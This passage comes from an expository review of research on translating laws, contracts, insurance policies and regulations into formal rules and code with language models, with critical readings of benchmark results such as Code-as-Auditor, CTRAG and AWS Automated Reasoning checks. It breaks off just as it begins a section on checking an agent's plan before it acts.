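If the term stays open, someone has to apply it to each case. A language model can do this quickly, but the *DRIP-R* results suggest that its decisions will vary with things that shouldn't matter. When Borkakoty and colleagues told the agent to be very helpful, it refused returns significantly less often than when they told it to be direct, and this held for all four models. Supplying a fixed rule for each ambiguity raised the score for adherence to the policy by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. But this is the "number" option again, and the score doesn't measure whether the chosen rule was right.

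The form of the question also matters. According to research reviewed in *Speaking of Language* (2026), leading models' judgments about whether a legal term covers a case correlate somewhat with people's, but a model can still give an implausible answer when forced to choose yes or no.

Past court decisions can help clarify vague terms. *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that drafts interpretations of such terms from Chinese court rulings. A legal expert chose 16 terms, including "dwelling". Theft in a dwelling usually brings a heavier sentence, but it is unclear whether a dormitory, a tent or a motorhome counts as one.

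The system finds judgments that cite the relevant article and use the vague term in the court's reasoning. A language model keeps those that explain why the term does or doesn't apply, and extracts the explanation. Cases where the court applied the term outnumber cases where it refused to by more than ten to one, so the system samples the two groups more evenly. The model then uses about 165 explanations per term to write an analysis, examples of where the term does and doesn't apply, and some guidance on discretion.

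To test the drafts, Luo and colleagues gave a model the facts of other cases and asked whether the term applied. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B with different kinds of help:

| Interpretation supplied | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 61.4 |
| From China's Supreme People's Court | 72.1% | 66.5 |
| Written by legal professionals | 72.1% | 65.3 |
| Written by the model without cases | 72.4% | 67.2 |
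| Drafted from court rulings | 75.0% | 70.9 |

The drafts helped the model more than the professionals' texts did, but it still got a quarter of the cases wrong. A program that always answered "yes" would have got about a third wrong, since "yes" was the right answer in about two-thirds of the test cases. Removing the examples from the drafts hurt performance much more than removing the analysis, which is some evidence against defining a vague term by abstract factors alone.

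One test case resembles Fuller's truck. A man visited a prostitute at her home by agreement and stole from her afterwards. A home is a dwelling in the ordinary sense, and the model classified it as one when it worked without an interpretation of the term. The court had ruled that it was not a dwelling, because she used the place for her business and not for family life. With the draft interpretation, the model reached the same answer as the court.

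Two legal experts also rated the interpretations out of 10. They gave the drafts 7.18 for accuracy and the professionals' texts 7.68, but preferred the drafts for readability (7.18 to 6.26) and comprehensiveness. Luo and colleagues suggest that experts revise such drafts and that judges keep the final decision. A person using a draft to decide is slower than a model, and people disagree too, but someone can ask that person for reasons and appeal the decision.

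### Can a solver check reasoning about an open term?

Heydari and Leowald argue that formal verification remains useful even when it can't settle the vague term. For a calculation such as a filing deadline, a program can prove that the result follows from the formalized rules. For an open-textured question, they propose that the program check the argument's structure by testing whether it covers every required factor, in the right order, with valid steps in between.

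Heydari and Leowald's main example is the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate activities that substantially affect trade between states. They list five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature" and whether its link to commerce is too remote. A language model must label each factor as supporting the regulation, opposing it or neutral, and give a written reason. The checker rejects an argument that omits a factor. It doesn't determine whether growing a plant at home is economic, and Heydari and Leowald accept that no formal system can supply that judgment.

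However, the structure builds in a position on constitutional law about how courts must reason. One check concerns a "jurisdictional hook", a clause that limits a statute to conduct connected with movement between states. Under that position, if the hook supports the regulation, the argument should have ended at an earlier stage, so the checker rejects any argument that counts the hook in the statute's favour at the five-factor stage.

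The main reason to doubt the whole approach comes from Linna and Linna, who argue that legislators deliberately use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to give courts discretion. Judges can then draw on unwritten social norms and common sense to do justice where a strict rule would fail. Linna and Linna conclude that such terms can't be broken down into well-defined factors. If they are right, a checklist replaces the standard with something narrower, much as the 14-day limit does.

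Heydari and Leowald reply to a related objection, that open texture pervades the law, by pointing to precedent, since each decision settles the term for similar facts. In an account they adapt from the philosopher John Horty, a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then treat a motorized scooter the same way, but it may not ban a child's tricycle, which presents no such danger. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the next court is free to decide either way.

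This works only while the precedent stands. In a footnote, Heydari and Leowald mention a US case about whether a dredge was a "vessel". The court of appeals treated an earlier ruling on a similar platform as settling the matter, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision. Company policies often have no body of published decisions.

The two positions are closest where a recognized test exists. If courts or a regulator have listed the factors that make a response time reasonable, a program can check that the complaints manager considered each one. The check would catch a manager who forgot to ask whether complaint 419 was urgent, but two managers who considered every factor and reached opposite conclusions about day 25 would both pass. Heydari and Leowald have not compared their design with other systems, so its practical benefit is uncertain.

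## Can contracts be translated into contract languages?

Unlike a statute, which applies to whole classes of people, a contract binds named parties to particular deliveries, payments and dates, and usually specifies what happens if one defaults. Lawyers distinguish *primary claims*, such as a buyer's claim to the goods, from *secondary claims*, such as a claim to compensation, which arise only when something goes wrong. Many contracts also give a party *powers*, which are rights to change the contract, for example by cancelling it or suspending the other side's duties.

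Unlike a permission, a power lets a party change duties. In DDL, `[P] cancel` means that a customer who cancels does nothing wrong, but it takes another rule to end the store's duty to deliver. Languages designed for contracts have this ability to change duties built in.

### A sale in Symboleo

Symboleo is a contract language from a research group at the University of Ottawa. Suppose that a store must deliver a computer before an agreed date, and that the customer may cancel if the store is late. In Symboleo's style, slightly simplified, this becomes:

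```
Domain saleDomain
  Customer  isA Role;
  Store     isA Role;
  Computer  isAn Asset with model: String;
  Delivered isAn Event with item: Computer;
endDomain

Contract ComputerSale (customer: Customer, store: Store,
                       computer: Computer, dueDate: Date)
Declarations
  delivered: Delivered with item := computer;

Obligations
  delivery: O(store, customer, true, WhappensBefore(delivered, dueDate));

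Powers
  cancel: Happens(Violated(obligations.delivery))
            -> P(customer, store, true, Terminated(self));

Constraints
  not(IsEqual(customer, store));
```

The domain model lists the kinds of party, thing and event involved. The `Contract` line has typed parameters, so the same specification works for any such sale once someone fills in the names and the date. An obligation lists the party that owes the duty, the party owed, any condition (`true` means none) and what has to happen. A power lists its holder first. The part before the arrow is a trigger, so the power to cancel doesn't exist until the store has missed the date. The constraint stops a store from selling to itself.

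If the store delivers two days late, the customer gains the power to end the contract, but nothing else changes until the customer uses it. A customer who still wants the computer can keep the contract going. A translation in which late delivery ends the contract automatically would remove that choice.

### The first experiments, in 2024

In November 2024, Zitouni, Anda and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate a four-clause computer sale contract into Symboleo (*Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts*). Under the contract, the store must deliver within 7 days. The customer must pay a deposit of 15–20% on the day of the order and the rest within 10 days of delivery. If delivery is late, the customer may cancel or take 5% off the price.

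The researchers tried 38 prompts, which combined Symboleo's grammar, a short explanation of its obligations, powers and events, up to three worked examples, and an emotional appeal about the user's dream career. The examples were a vaccine supply contract, an energy supply agreement and a meat sale. The researchers checked the output by hand for 16 types of error and gave each error points, so a lower total is better. Serious errors, such as a missing party or condition, counted 4 points; medium ones, such as wrong logic, counted 3; and minor ones, such as a missing keyword, counted 2.

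| Prompt | Number of prompts | Error points |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar, no examples | 1 | 177 |
| No grammar, all three examples | 1 | 64 |
| Grammar, no examples | 4 | 149–199 |
| Grammar, vaccine example with or without energy | 12 | 8–27 |
| Grammar, examples that include the meat sale | 20 | 29–51 |

Examples made by far the largest difference, and the grammar did little without them. Three examples did worse than the vaccine contract alone because adding the meat sale contract led GPT-4o to leave out environment variables. These variables hold values that come from outside while the contract runs, such as the amount a customer actually pays, and the meat sale's specification has none.

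Violations of the grammar, mishandled environment variables and faulty syntax made up 49% of all errors. One of the grammar errors is also a legal error:

```
faulty:   reducePrice: Happens(Violated(obligations.delivery))
            -> P(customer, store, true,
                 Happens(priceReduced) and Happens(paidAfterReduction))

correct:  reducePrice: Happens(Violated(obligations.delivery))
            -> P(customer, store, true, Triggered(obligations.oReducePrice))
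```

A power has to change somebody's legal position. In the correct version, the customer's choice brings a new duty into force, to pay the reduced price. The faulty version lists two events instead and creates no duty. (A complete specification must also end the duty to pay the original price, or the customer will owe both.)

Four other models of the time were tested on two of the prompts. With three examples and no grammar, they scored 31 to 54, compared with 64 for GPT-4o. With everything included, they scored 27 to 35, compared with 39 for GPT-4o. Scores for the same prompt varied by up to 8 points between runs, so some of the second gap may be due to chance. All the prompts used the same short contract, and nobody ran the output through a Symboleo parser. The models are now two years old, but the effect of the meat sale example still supports choosing examples that contain every feature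 the new contract needs.

### Filling in a template

*A Web-Based Environment for the Specification and Generation of Smart Legal Contracts* (Meloche, Sivakumar and colleagues, September 2025), from the same group, describes a way to avoid free translation. An expert first writes a contract template and its Symboleo specification by hand. The person drafting a particular contract can then add phrases only at marked places, in a controlled English that the software can translate by fixed rules.

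Their example is a contract under which a "prosumer", a household or business that both uses and produces electricity, sells power to a buyer. If the drafter adds "between [start date] and [end date]" to the delivery clause, the software changes the obligation:

```
before:  O(prosumer, buyer, true, Happens(evt_dispatch))
after:   O(prosumer, buyer, true,
           HappensWithin(evt_dispatch, Interval(start_date, end_date)))
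```

Without the added phrase, the duty has no deadline, so the prosumer can never be late and the buyer never gains the power to terminate for delay.

A second tool turns the specification into a program that monitors the contract. About 40 lines of Symboleo become roughly 600 lines of JavaScript. Nine changes to the template each altered between 2% and 8% of that code. A programmer would otherwise have to make those edits by hand in several files. The Symboleo output usually needs a little tidying by hand. The controlled English can't yet express events that contain "not" or "and", or conditions such as a voltage outside its limits. Meloche and colleagues mention language models only as a future way to accept freer wording.

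Free translation can be used on any contract, but an error can occur anywhere in the result, so someone has to review all of it. With a template, experts review most of the specification once, and each new contract adds only a few phrases to review. That effort is worthwhile when many contracts share the same text. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half the text in international company acquisitions changes little or not at all from deal to deal. A template helps least with the rest, which the parties negotiate.

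### Insurance policies

People can also supply the vocabulary and let a model write the rules. Kant, Nabi and colleagues tested this on health insurance in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (February 2025). They first asked models nine yes/no questions about a simplified hospital policy. In the "unguided" setting, the models translated both the policy and the claims into Prolog. In the "guided" setting, they also received a list of the facts that every claim would contain. The researchers then used the guided method on two longer sections of a real student health plan, one about assisted reproduction and one about infertility. For these sections, the models also received a description of existing rules they could call.

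| Policy and method | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified policy, direct answer | 78% | 88%* | – | 81% |
| Simplified policy, unguided Prolog | 60% | 89%* | – | 63% |
| Simplified policy, guided Prolog | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Assisted reproduction, guided Prolog | 56% | 95% | 58% | 72% |
| Infertility, guided Prolog | 37% | 87% | 72% | 47% |

(* o1-preview, an earlier version.)

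Without guidance, six of the seven models did worse when they wrote Prolog programs than when they answered directly, often because the programs were too ambiguous to give a verdict. The jump to 100% overstates the effect of the list of facts, since the guided test used claims that were already in Prolog. Only o1 did well on the longer sections, which are a harder test.

The errors resemble those in the complaints code. The simplified policy excludes injuries from activities such as firefighting and excludes anyone aged 80 or over. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the two exclusions with "and", which denied cover only to people aged 80 or over who were injured in such activities. In the section on assisted reproduction, women aged 39 or over need a hormone test from the past six months, and a stricter rule on test results starts at 40. GPT-4o encoded the age limit of 40 but missed the age limit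 of 39.

*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) covers a much larger set of cases, 814 medical procedures under each of seven health plans. A search model trained on passages marked by about 20 medical coding experts finds the parts of a plan that govern a procedure. GPT-4.1 describes the procedure with yes/no attributes such as `is_surgical` and writes rules from those parts. A rule engine then picks the matching rule and shows it to a human reviewer, who makes the coverage decision.

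The rules gave the right answer for 87% of procedures, compared with 82% when GPT-4.1 read the whole plan and answered directly. But when GPT-4.1 answered from the retrieved passages alone, it got 92%, and o3 and GPT-5-mini got 94%. The rules' lead over GPT-4.1 reading the whole plan therefore seems to come from the retrieval. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that roughly three-quarters or more of the procedures were covered, so a program that always answered "covered" would have scored only somewhat lower than the rules.

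Cost is the stronger argument for the rules. Pokharel and colleagues estimate that the rules cost $22 for 11,000 procedures, after a one-off $2,680 to train the search model, compared with $4,840 for GPT-5-mini. The GPT-5-mini estimate looks too high. It comes to 44 cents per procedure, but reading ten passages of 1,500 tokens each would cost less than half a cent at the prices they quote. The rules should still be cheaper at scale, because applying them requires no language model.

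In 73.5% of the wrong cases, a rule applied but lacked the right attribute, often because the model had missed it in a long list. These errors look like normal results because they come with a rule and a matching passage. In the remaining cases no rule applied, which a reviewer can easily notice.

### Finding clauses that conflict

A solver can also check a formal contract for clauses that the parties can't carry out. Khoja and colleagues built ContractCheck to do this for agreements to buy companies. Users match each clause by hand to a library block with a fixed logical meaning. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether each claim can be performed and whether the contract as a whole can be carried out.

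In their invented example, Eva sells her pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, with the transfer due on day 28. The last clause says that a bank holds the bakery as security, which in German law makes the bank its owner. For a transfer on day *d*, the solver has to satisfy

```
owner(Bakery) = Bank  ∧  d ≥ 28  ∧  owner(Bakery) = Eva
```

This is impossible because `owner` gives each object only one owner, so ContractCheck flags the two clauses. The contract as a whole can still be completed if Chris pays on day 28, gets no bakery and withdraws on day 29. Checking only whether a contract can be completed would miss the problem.

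The dates conflict too. Eva guarantees that the bakery can make 10,000 pretzels a day. If it can't, Chris has 14 days after the transfer to complain, Eva has 28 days to fix the problem, and she then has 14 days to pay compensation. The last payment can fall on day 84, but claims under the guarantee expire on day 70, 42 days after the transfer.

To test ContractCheck realistically, Khoja and colleagues planted five faults in a 21-page contract based on a standard German template. One fault set a minimum compensation of €20,000 but capped all compensation at 1% of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000, so the seller would never have to pay compensation. ContractCheck found all five faults, and no solver query took more than 30 milliseconds. However, the same team chose the faults and designed the checks, and they don't claim that the tool finds every inconsistency.

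A contract can also be translated wrongly and still be consistent, as the bakery example shows. The contract text printed in the paper gives Chris €100 for every 100 pretzels the bakery falls short, but the block that encodes this clause calculates €1,000. If the bakery makes only 8,000 pretzels a day, Chris should get €2,000 under the text and €20,000 under the block. Neither amount conflicts with another clause, so the solver can't detect the mistake.

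### When the contract runs as code

The bakery error would be more serious if the formal contract also moved the money. Stipula is a language for contracts that run as programs. In *Pacta sunt servanda*, Crafa, Laneve and Sartor (2021) built it around agreement, permissions, violations and obligations. In the bike rental example from *Decidability Problems for Micro-Stipula* (2025), the program itself holds the bike's access code and the customer's money.

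If such a program held Eva's €40,000 and used the faulty block, it would send Chris €20,000, and Eva would have to recover €18,000 from him, whatever a court later decided about which text prevails. In an analysis tool, the same mistake would produce a wrong number that somebody could question before anyone pays.

Money can also get stuck. Crafa and Laneve describe a "liquidity" analysis, which identifies contracts that never freeze an asset forever. For example, the program for the computer sale might hold the deposit, and the translator might have written the power to cancel but no step that returns the money. If the customer cancels, all duties end and no remaining instruction releases the deposit. With a paper contract, the store could simply pay it back.

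Formal proof can rule out some of these faults. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (Hähnle, Laneve and Veschetti, 2025) translates Stipula contracts into annotated Java and uses an existing verification tool to prove that they meet their specifications. This is fully automatic for a large class of contracts. But someone has to state the required properties correctly, and a proof about the program doesn't cover the facts that people or sensors report to it. If a courier forgets to record a delivery, the program may charge the store a late fee even though the computer arrived on time.

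Some researchers have language models write the executable code directly. In *Legal Compliance Evaluation of Smart Contracts Generated By Large Language Models* (2025), four models from 2024 turn contracts, most of them from Symboleo's collection, into Solidity, a programming language for blockchains. Six prompts guide the model through the contract's main elements and the assumptions it has to make before it writes the code. This approach produces no Symboleo specification that a lawyer or a model checker could examine first.

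Human review may not catch the errors that the checks miss. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small test in which a January 2024 version of ChatGPT translated four legal statements into reified input/output logic. The author ran the code and judged the results, but didn't notice three of the failures until preparing the paper. A safer first step is to have the program monitor the contract and send alerts, as Meloche and colleagues intend for their generated code. Automatic payments would be allowed only after people have checked the program's results against the contract on real transactions.

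## Can regulations be turned into automatic compliance checks?

A compliance check needs two translations. One turns the regulation into rules, and the other turns the evidence, such as logs, web pages or building plans, into facts. A program can then apply the rules to the facts, but a mistake in either translation can produce a wrong verdict.

*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows both. A South Korean agency outsourced the processing of 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 but disclosed this on its website only in October 2021. Under Article 26(2) of the country's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), people must be able to look up such details at any time.

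| Rule | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Violation if disclosure began after outsourcing | Outsourced June 2020, disclosed October 2021 | Violation (correct) |
| Violation if there is no disclosure | The same | No violation |
| Violation if disclosure began after outsourcing | Outsourced June 2020, disclosed June 2020 | No violation |

The second row has a bad rule, and the third has a bad fact. A lawyer can find the first mistake by comparing the rule with Article 26(2), but finding the second requires checking the website's history. A language model that judged this case directly made the first kind of mistake when it concluded that the agency had complied because it had disclosed the outsourcing.

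### Turning provisions into code

Kim and colleagues' system, published in September 2026, has GPT-5 write each provision as code with three parts: a condition for when the provision applies, a condition for complying with it, and any effect on other provisions. An organization violates a provision if the first condition holds and the second fails. The program treats the regulation as a tree and works down it, skipping the paragraphs of any article that doesn't apply.

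The conditions are built from yes/no questions, which several articles can share. A second prompt scores each draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the questions are concrete and whether the code follows the provision's logic. GPT-5 revises the code for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the highest-scoring draft.

For each case, the system then splits every question into four, about the responsible party, the action, the time and the place, a division that comes from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. For the facial images, one of the four is whether the agency disclosed the details in June 2020. Each answer can be true, false or absent, and the answer to the original question is true only if all four answers are true.

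Kim and colleagues tested the system on 406 decisions by South Korea's privacy regulator and on EU AI Act and GDPR cases from PrivaCI-Bench, a benchmark of court cases, privacy policies and invented scenarios. The task was to name the violated articles. Four of the five baselines also had GPT-5 rewrite the regulation first, in a simpler or more logical form, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, then judged the cases for every method. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, with recall in brackets:

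| Form of the regulation | EU AI Act | GDPR | PIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 46.0 (96.0) | 43.5 (72.8) | 29.4 (87.5) |
| Descriptions of information flows | 77.3 (87.4) | 57.8 (55.9) | 31.7 (27.6) |
| Agent, modality and action | 69.0 (80.4) | 43.0 (43.8) | 29.4 (32.7) |
| Combinations of atoms | 48.0 (51.3) | 47.0 (48.6) | 40.1 (60.8) |
| First-order logic | 87.6 (82.9) | 51.9 (54.2) | 43.0 (60.5) |
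| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 (84.5) | 61.2 (74.7) | 55.3 (80.0) |

The PIPA scores imply a precision of about 42%. For every 100 real violations, the system finds 80 and also reports roughly 110 that didn't happen. Direct answers find 87 or 88 but produce about 400 false alarms.

These results show that code helps a small model, but they don't show that it beats a strong model reading the law directly. Kim and colleagues compared the system with stronger models on two other tasks, judging whether a sales call violates the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Telemarketing Sales Rule and answering SARA's yes/no tax questions. On telemarketing, Code-as-Auditor got 92.0% right and GPT-5 alone got 90.7%. On tax, it got 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 78.8% for GPT-5. Both leads are roughly within the variation between runs. Kordjamshidi and colleagues measured at least 90% for GPT-5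 on SARA's yes/no questions, so a better prompt might have reversed the tax result. It is more certain that Qwen, which scored 44.6% and 40.3% alone, can roughly match GPT-5 when given code that GPT-5 wrote once.

The system's draft scores are a weak test of faithfulness. When Kim and colleagues allowed 14 rounds, F1 on PIPA fell by 16.3 points, which would put it below that of first-order logic. The system keeps the draft with the highest score, so extra rounds can't lower that score, yet the verdicts got worse. Kim and colleagues also chose the limit of ten rounds using results on the same datasets, which inflates the published figures. They acknowledge that their loop doesn't certify that the code preserves the meaning of the statute.

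The test also made the second translation easier because GPT-5 had already condensed each PIPA decision into a short description containing the main legal points. An auditor looking for the October 2021 date would instead start with the agency's files.

### Checks on software and buildings

Some compliance checks don't require translating documents into facts. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (Xue, Chen and Zhang, 2026) generates tests for regulated software, such as a stock exchange's trading system. Each test supplies its own facts, such as a made-up order, and specifies what the software should do with them.

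The RAFT system first tries to spell out the background knowledge that regulations leave unstated. GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each list the field's concepts from regulations and past test cases, and RAFT keeps those that at least two models include. But for the format of the requirements and the criteria for testability, it combines all three models' suggestions, because an omission there could do more harm than an extra item. A model then writes each rule as an if-then requirement, a parser checks the syntax, and a test generator picks values on both sides of each limit.

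One of their examples is a New York Stock Exchange rule that defines a "block" as at least 10,000 shares, or stock with a market value of at least $200,000. In shorter notation, the generated requirement is:

```
Trade ∧ BlockMethod ∧ Security ∧ Shares ≥ 10,000 ∨ Price ≥ $200,000  →  Succeed
```

The requirement has no brackets, so under the usual reading of "and" and "or", anything priced at $200,000 or more succeeds, whether or not it is a block trade. `Price` is also a poor name for the value of the whole block. The rule only defines a block, but the requirement makes the trade succeed even if, say, the seller doesn't own the shares.

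Xue and colleagues compared RAFT's tests with those that companies use. Across six sets of financial rules, RAFT's average F1 was 91.7, compared with 93.9 for three human testers and 21.9 for models that wrote tests directly from the rules. Its F1 was 92.7 on traffic rules and 94.3 on power-grid standards. Generating and reviewing the financial tests took about 2.5 hours with RAFT, versus 5.7 hours for the testers.

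Nobody ran these tests, because financial institutions would not release their software. The scores therefore measure how closely the tests resemble existing ones, and RAFT may have an advantage because it gives its models past test cases when they build the concept list. If the companies misread a rule in the same way, a test that repeated their misreading would count as correct.

Much of the evidence about buildings is also already machine-readable, because architects design them as digital models that record the size and position of every door, stair and pipe. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn 12 rules, mostly from US building codes, into Python scripts that run inside the design program Revit. If a script crashes, the language model receives the error message and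 tries again.

Eight models attempted five of the rules. Grok had the highest "success rate", 76.7%, followed by DeepSeek with 33.3%, while ChatGPT 4.0 reached 13.2%. The measure is the number of working scripts divided by the number of attempts, so a script that runs on the second try scores 50% even if its verdicts are wrong. The models are now out of date, but the way the scripts misread rules is still instructive:

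- **Doors.** The rule requires a width of 36 inches for the required exit. The script applied this to every door in a house and flagged nine of 14, including two less than 16 inches wide that can hardly be exits.
- **Rooms.** Each home needs one habitable room of at least 120 square feet, and most others need only 70. The script, as described, flags every habitable room under 120, so a lawful 100-square-foot bedroom fails.
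- **Ventilation.** An office needs 5 cubic feet of outdoor air a minute per person plus 0.06 per square foot. The script checks only the second part. A 1,000-square-foot office for ten people needs 110 cubic feet a minute but passes with 60.

The first two errors cause false alarms, while the third lets a badly ventilated office pass. Machine-readable evidence doesn't prevent any of them, because the mistakes are in the rules.

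### Letting a model judge the evidence

A system can also check compliance without formal rules. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) turns each requirement into a question for a language model, such as whether a company assigns roles for responding to security incidents. A search program retrieves the four most relevant passages from the company's documents, and the model answers "compliant", "non-compliant" or "no evidence". The final version counts "no evidence" as non-compliant.

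The data are 45 documents and 240 requirements from one organization, with verdicts by professional analysts. The best setup, which used GPT-4 and passages of 800 characters, detected failures with 71.9% precision and 85.3% recall. These percentages are consistent with 183 requirements, including 75 failures, of which the system caught 64 and missed 11, while raising 25 false alarms.

Before the change to "no evidence", GPT-4 recognized only 55% of the non-compliant cases. Much of the apparent improvement comes from merging the two categories, because confusing one with the other no longer counts as an error.

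The system still follows rules, but some of them are in the prompt's worked examples. At first, when a vendor relied on a cloud provider to meet a requirement, the models failed the vendor and the analysts passed it. Roman and colleagues added examples of the analysts' practice to the prompt, and the models then followed it. In a formal system, that practice would have to be a separate rule, which a lawyer could find and dispute.

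CTRAG's F1 of 78.1 is for yes/no verdicts on a company's documents, while Code-as-Auditor's 55.3 on PIPA is for picking the right articles out of a whole statute, so the higher score doesn't show that CTRAG works better. F1 also depends on the share of failures. A program that called all 183 of CTRAG's requirements failures would have an F1 of 58.1, which is higher than Code-as-Auditor's score on PIPA. A fair comparison would give both systems the same files, requirements and model. The closest to this is Pokharel and colleagues' insurance study, where GPT-4.1 did better answering from retrieved passages than through generated rules.

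### Amazon's 99%

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. If an employee asks about parental leave, for example, the tool checks whether the chatbot's answer follows from the staff handbook.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues describe how a language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules for an SMT solver. A program then merges variables with similar meanings. Staff can run test questions and read the rules in plain English. Fixed templates produce the English version so that no model can add anything to it. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the tool also links every rule to the sentences that support it and scores how completely and accurately the rules cover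 the document.

For each answer, several models independently translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. The solver compares the translations by meaning. By default, the tool reports the translation as ambiguous unless three models agree. If they do, the solver determines whether the claim follows from the policy (valid), contradicts it (invalid) or could be true or false (satisfiable).

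In An and colleagues' example, a chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary senior price with tax is $35.75, but buying $15 of park credit for $9 brings the total down to $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount. The solver finds both scenarios and returns "satisfiable". Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

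The cross-check covers only the translation of the answer, so it can't reveal a wrong rule in the stored policy.

In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". An and colleagues' paper reports more than 99% for a different measure, which they call soundness:

```
soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)
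```

They tested the tool on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 followed from the policy and 558 did not. The last row of the table is calculated from those totals:

| Method | Valid statements approved | Other statements approved | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations, all must agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| One translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 judging directly, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
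| Approve nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

A tool can achieve perfect soundness by never approving anything. Amazon's strictest setting approved only 15% of the valid statements, and about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong. It made the fewest wrong approvals of the three real methods, which is what An and colleagues designed it to do. If the advertised 99% refers to soundness, it does not mean the tool detects 99% of correct responses.

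Even when Automated Reasoning checks correctly approve an answer, the approval covers only what the tool's variables can express. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who claims they can submit homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the tool may approve the claim. The tool only reports its findings, so a company using it needs its own software to decide whether to block an answer.

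### Cross-references and amendments

Kim and colleagues count 85 internal cross-references in PIPA across 76 articles, a higher density than in the GDPR or the AI Act. Code-as-Auditor handles them through shared questions and the "effect" part of each provision. For instance, the code for Article 15(3) can lift the consent requirement in Article 15(1) when its exception applies. Removing the three-part template lowered F1 by 30.9 points on PIPA and 1.6 points on the AI Act. This fits the idea that structure matters most in a heavily cross-referenced law, though the two sets of cases also differ in other ways.

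A rule can also refer to information it doesn't contain. One New York Stock Exchange rule allows certain bond orders only during the "Core Bond Trading Session". RAFT marks this rule as untestable because it doesn't give the session's hours. That is safer than guessing, but someone still has to supply the hours and update them if they change.

None of the experiments tested how much of a translation remains usable after a regulation is amended. In principle, Code-as-Auditor needs to regenerate only the amended article. But articles share questions, so changing one question can affect provisions that the legislature did not amend. Old test cases help find these side effects if someone first updates the expected answers where the law has changed.

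AWS keeps numbered versions of each policy, so staff can edit a draft while the old version stays in use. Auditors also need the old versions, because last year's conduct has to be checked against last year's rules. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes a function, which AWS added in June 2026, that rewrites variable descriptions to make ambiguous translations less common. Such a rewrite can change how the tool translates an answer even when no rule has changed, so the policy needs retesting then too.

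The data that a check reads can also differ between building models. Madireddy and colleagues had to tell the language models where Revit stores certain objects, because designers define them in different ways. A script that works on one architect's building model may not find the same objects in another's.

### Missing evidence and the cost of errors

The systems treat missing evidence in different ways:

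| System | Result when evidence is missing |
|---|---|
| Code-as-Auditor | No violation, but the question stays on a list for review |
| CTRAG | Non-compliant |
| Ventilation script | An air vent without a recorded flow adds nothing, so the room may fail |
| Amazon's tool | "Satisfiable" if the missing fact could change the answer |

Code-as-Auditor follows the rule that whoever alleges a violation must prove it, which suits a regulator's decision. CTRAG treats a vendor without documents for a requirement as probably not meeting it, which suits a company choosing suppliers. Neither system distinguishes evidence that doesn't exist from evidence it failed to find. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this for their system. In CTRAG, a failed search counts against the vendor. A useful report would therefore list the documents searched and separate "not found" from "contradicted". Nguyen and colleagues'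 GDPR system had a related problem with violations by omission.

The better default also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. CTRAG missed 11 failures and raised 25 false alarms. If people reviewed all 183 requirements and judged them correctly, they would miss nothing but would examine 108 compliant ones. Reviewing only the requirements CTRAG flags would avoid 83 of those needless reviews but miss the 11 failures. Reviewing everything is better if a missed failure does more than about 7.5 times as much harm as a needless review, as it easily could for a security flaw in a bank's supplier. Roman and colleagues report that the system cut reviewers' effort by about 60% at a large professional services firm, but that figure doesn't account for the harm from missed failures.

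The same calculation works for Amazon's tool. Requiring three matching translations instead of one prevents 17 wrong approvals but withholds 148 more valid answers. The stricter setting is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least nine times as harmful as a withheld answer. That may well be true for a chatbot that tells customers whether they can get a refund, but it probably isn't for one that explains a park's ticket prices.

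## How is an agent's plan checked against formal rules before it acts?

Most of the compliance checks described so far examined past conduct. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling outside programs, and each request to such a program is a *tool call*. Many agents write a plan of their tool calls before making any, so a checker can reject the plan before there is anything to undo.

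### From a plan to a counterexample

Suppose a phone company's agent plans to deal with a customer's complaint in this order:

```
1. openComplaint
2. closeComplaint
3. askConsent
```

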